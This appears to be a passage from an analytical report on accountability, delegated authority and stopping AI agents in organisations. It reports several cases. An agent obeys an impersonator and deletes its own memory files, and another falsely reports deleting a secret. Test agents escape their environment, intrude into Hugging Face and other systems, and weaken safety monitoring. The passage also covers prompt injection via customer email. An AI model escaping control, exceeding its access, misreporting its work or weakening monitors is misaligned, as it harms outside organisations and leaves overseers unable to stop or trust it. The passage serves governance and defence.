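Pausing is the easiest of these tasks to hand over to an agent, because a mistaken pause usually does little harm and a person can reverse it. An agent that approves requests isn't subject to approval fatigue, but a single flaw in it can affect thousands of cases before anyone checks.

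Agents are less dependable at recognising when they need help. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which an agent at level 3 can tell that a task exceeds its competence and pass it to a person. The paper places the agents in its tests at level 2, although they could install software and rewrite their own instructions, which suits level 4. A manager therefore can't treat an agent's silence as a sign that the work is going well.

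Sorting evidence is a more promising use. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and left more than 17,000 logged events. One analyst would have needed about 280 hours to spend a minute on each. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI tools reconstructed the intrusion in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained attack commands. It then used an openly available model on its own machines. Auditors who plan to rely on AI should check beforehand whether the tool's safeguards will block the evidence.

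Someone should also check what the software discards. Suppose it marks 15,000 events as harmless and 75 of them are important. A random sample of 300 would miss all 75 about 22% of the time, so finding none is only moderately reassuring. An agent's report on its own work is even weaker evidence. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent reported that it had deleted a secret, although the data could still be recovered.

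### Can an AI agent be accountable?

An agent can supply information and answer questions about its actions, which are the first two phases of accountability. The usual argument that it cannot be accountable concerns the third phase, the consequences. An agent has no money to compensate a customer and no career to lose. It is also unclear what a board would punish, because the retailer might run 50 copies of an agent at once, and a copy started tomorrow might have no record of today's mistake. Many of the experts on the 2026 panel also feared that firms would use agents as an excuse.

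The best argument that an AI agent could be held accountable is that accountability does not require human feelings. Bovens's definition covers companies, which cannot feel shame or go to prison. A company can pay damages because the law lets it own property. The law could likewise let an agent hold a deposit for compensating customers, and require it to keep one identity and a record of its errors. After a bad judgement, a firm could cut the agent's spending limit or retrain it, which might change its conduct more reliably than a reprimand changes a manager's. If the purpose of accountability is to prevent and repair harm, an arrangement that did both might be enough.

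This reply is fairly strong on prevention. But a person or company has to fund the deposit and bears the loss when a customer draws on it. People must also decide whether to retrain the agent or reduce its limit, and they may have chosen the limit that caused the harm. Companies answer for harm partly because people inside them stand to lose something, as under the UK's Senior Managers Regime. An agent that owned its earnings, had a lasting identity and was more careful when it could lose them would be a harder case.

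For now, naming an accountable person in advance avoids an argument afterwards. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that disabled its owner's email at another person's request. They leave open whether the fault lay with that person, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers who gave the agent such wide powers, or the company that trained the model.

### Who lent the agent its authority?

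Surapani and colleagues describe how authority passes from a person to the organisation that operates the main agent, then to that agent, any further agents it starts and finally the tool that carries out the action. Each grant of authority should record who gave it, for what and until when, and should be no wider than the grant it came from. They warn that authority can drift when further agents have their own logins, memories and instructions.

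Suppose the retailer's refund agent starts a second agent to look up parcels, and gives it a copy of its login because the engineers found that simplest. The login also works for payments, so the lookup agent can pay refunds, although the finance controller approved payments by the refund agent only. If the payment system applies the €5,000 daily limit to each agent separately, the two can pay out €10,000 a day, and with ten lookup agents the total would be €55,000.

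Separate logins do not remove the problem. Suppose customer service lets the lookup agent add notes to orders, and the refund rule accepts a note of a customer's complaint as the second sign of non-delivery. If the agent can also request refunds, it can write the evidence for its own requests. Nobody approved that combination of permissions, although the head of customer service approved the notes and the finance controller approved the refunds.

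A better record of the grants would look like this:

| Lender | Borrower | Purpose and limits | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance controller | Refund agent | Refunds up to €100 each, and €5,000 a day including those paid by any agent it starts | The rule's review date |
| Refund agent, under the controller's grant | Lookup agent | Reading the tracking data for one order; no notes or payments | After ten minutes, or when the controller's grant ends |

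The payment system has to enforce these limits, because recording them doesn't prevent an agent from exceeding them. The second grant also has to lapse when the duty officer pauses the refund agent, or the lookup agent may keep working. Perez sees this as a general problem with AI agents, because many companies share control of them and stopping an agent at one point can leave activity running elsewhere. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where that is possible. For the retailer, those points would include the payment provider and the company whose computers run the agent. The proposal fits Perez's incident data, in which the technology to stop highly autonomous systems was missing more often than the authority to do so.

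Even a complete record of who granted the agent its authority does not show where an instruction came from. A customer's email could contain an instruction to send a refund, and the agent might follow it using the retailer's authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore want software to check both who granted the authority and what content prompted the action. Shapira and colleagues consider the weakness structural, because a language model receives instructions and ordinary text in the same form.

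### The agent that obeyed a stranger

Shapira and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, files and access to Discord, a chat service, and let twenty researchers try to mislead them for two weeks. One researcher, the stranger whom Perez describes, took the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where it had already been talking with the researcher, the agent checked the permanent user number behind the name and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of that conversation. There it accepted the name and obeyed, even deleting the files that held its memory and instructions.

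The agent's instructions named its owner, but it had no reliable way to verify who was speaking. Storing the owner's permanent user ID in those instructions would have helped on Discord, though not on a service without such IDs. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The case shows that impersonation was possible, but not how often it would work, and newer agents may do better.

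Organisations already deal with people who impersonate senior staff. A careful clerk who gets an urgent call from "the director" rings back on a known number. With an AI agent, the payment system can do the equivalent by checking the requester's login and recorded authority, regardless of what the requester tells the agent. The proof required should depend on the possible damage. Any logged-in employee might be allowed to request a short pause, but deleting records or adding an administrator should require the named role holder to confirm through a second channel.

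A second agent does not necessarily make the check safer. In the same study, two agents correctly rejected a fraudulent email claiming that someone had taken over an account. However, they checked the claim by asking that same account, and each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation.

### Teams of agents that check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether agents behave as safely in a team as alone. In their main experiment, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals: to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. That alone would cost

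27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500 = $144,500

or $1,445 per patient. Nobody could meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one the software favoured.

In some runs a single agent did all the work. In others a manager agent split it among eight coding agents, which could not message one another. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

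The researchers had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix the problem. Teams generally did these three things less. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the analysis accounted for these behaviours, which statistically explain about 84% of the gap. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but not the behaviours, so this does not prove that less checking caused the gap.

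It helped when the manager either appointed one coding agent as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file, or wrote a safety specification for the whole team.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5, which could be chance |
| Safety specification | 15 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 |

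The lead increased testing and repair, while the specification probably made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. Neither was reliable for every model alone, but together they brought teams close to the single agent's results or above them. Three other measures did not reliably close the gap: having agents review each other's work, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety, and telling agents to escalate concerns to the manager. Escalation rules help little if no agent runs the test that would reveal the problem.

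The explanation was weaker in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to choose between popular and accurate articles. Teams recommended more misinformation than single agents, but the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of that gap, a share that was not statistically significant. Combining the lead and the specification still helped. The results also depend on treating the single agent's choice as the right one. Software that treated every patient would catch all the sepsis cases at $4,000 each, and a hospital with limited beds might reasonably prefer something in between.

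### Do the findings apply to human teams?

Srinivasan and colleagues compare their results with research on bystanders and with the Challenger disaster, but they did not test people. Agents may stay within their assigned parts because developers train them to follow instructions closely, while employees may do so because they fear a manager or expect a colleague to act. The remedies could therefore work differently for agents and employees. An agent appointed as safety lead has no bonus at stake, whereas the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA worried about what would happen if they reported being pressured.

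The study could compare arrangements in a way that accident reports cannot, because it ran the same project many times and assigned the arrangements at random. Its results give a reason to try a named safety lead in human teams, particularly where no one has all the relevant information, as with the 737 MAX. A large firm could appoint leads in half of its project teams, chosen at random, then plant faults and compare how many each half finds. The findings apply more directly to firms that use teams of AI agents, though all five models in the study came from one company. A person would still have to decide what the lead agent may change, and answer for the result.

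### Who could have stopped OpenAI's agents?

The intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had been testing how well unreleased models could attack computer systems, and some got out of the test environment. The table below draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

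| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent use an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI's security team dealt with an outage that agents had caused, and testing resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI asked whether it was affected itself |
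| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate more widely and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen logins, learned that it already had, and realised whose agents were responsible |

OpenAI could switch off the agents but did not know they were in Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face, which could defend its systems but not switch off the agents, therefore stopped the intrusion first. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own tests four days after the public announcement.

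By then, people in several roles at OpenAI had made mistakes. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. The on-call staff could have stopped the test in June but did not. Testing then resumed after the security team had repaired the known faults, but before anyone understood what the agents had been doing.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to continue, as the Columbia board thought it should. OpenAI also says its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate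 was made with hindsight, and the June alert shows that staff can receive a warning and still let a test run.

Outsiders could not ask about incidents they had not heard of. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an earlier case, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it, though unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, at least ten weeks later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A firm that runs agents should name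 someone outside the team involved to notify the people affected, and set a deadline for doing so.

### When harm is faster than people

Thirty minutes is a short time for a person to investigate an alert, but it can be too long to wait before stopping a system. OpenAI's agents took several hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a pause within half an hour of an early alert could have prevented much of the damage. But at the rate Knight Capital was losing money, a half-hour delay would have cost about $300 million.

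If a fault causes losses at a rate r, and people take a time t to notice it and stop the system, the loss is r × t. A firm that can bear a loss of at most M can rely on people alone only if

r ≤ M / t

Suppose the larger retailer can bear a loss of £5,000 and its staff need half an hour to stop a fault. The staff can keep losses within that limit only if a fault costs no more than £10,000 an hour, but the agent could lose £20,000 an hour. The retailer would have to halve what the agent can pay out in an hour, or install an automatic stop that acts within 15 minutes.

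Whoever sets that limit holds the decision authority, even if they think of it as a technical setting. They decide how much the firm may lose before the automatic stop takes effect, and how many genuine refunds a false alarm may delay. Shariff argues more generally that AI agents move power to the people who control their objectives and permissions. An engineer who doubles the limit because the automatic stop keeps interrupting tests has approved a larger possible loss. The finance controller should have to approve that change, like any other change to the refund rules.

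OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown without human involvement, as dangerous readings already do at chemical plants. A fixed limit is easy to test in advance, whereas an AI monitor can detect dangers that nobody listed but may mistake harmless behaviour for a danger. The retailer could use a fixed limit on payments as its main protection and let an AI monitor pause the agent if anything else looks wrong.

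An agent must not be able to change its own limits or the systems that monitor it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News. At a retailer, for example, a refund agent's login should give it no access to the payment limit, the monitor or the log, so that it cannot change them even if a careless instruction seems to allow it.
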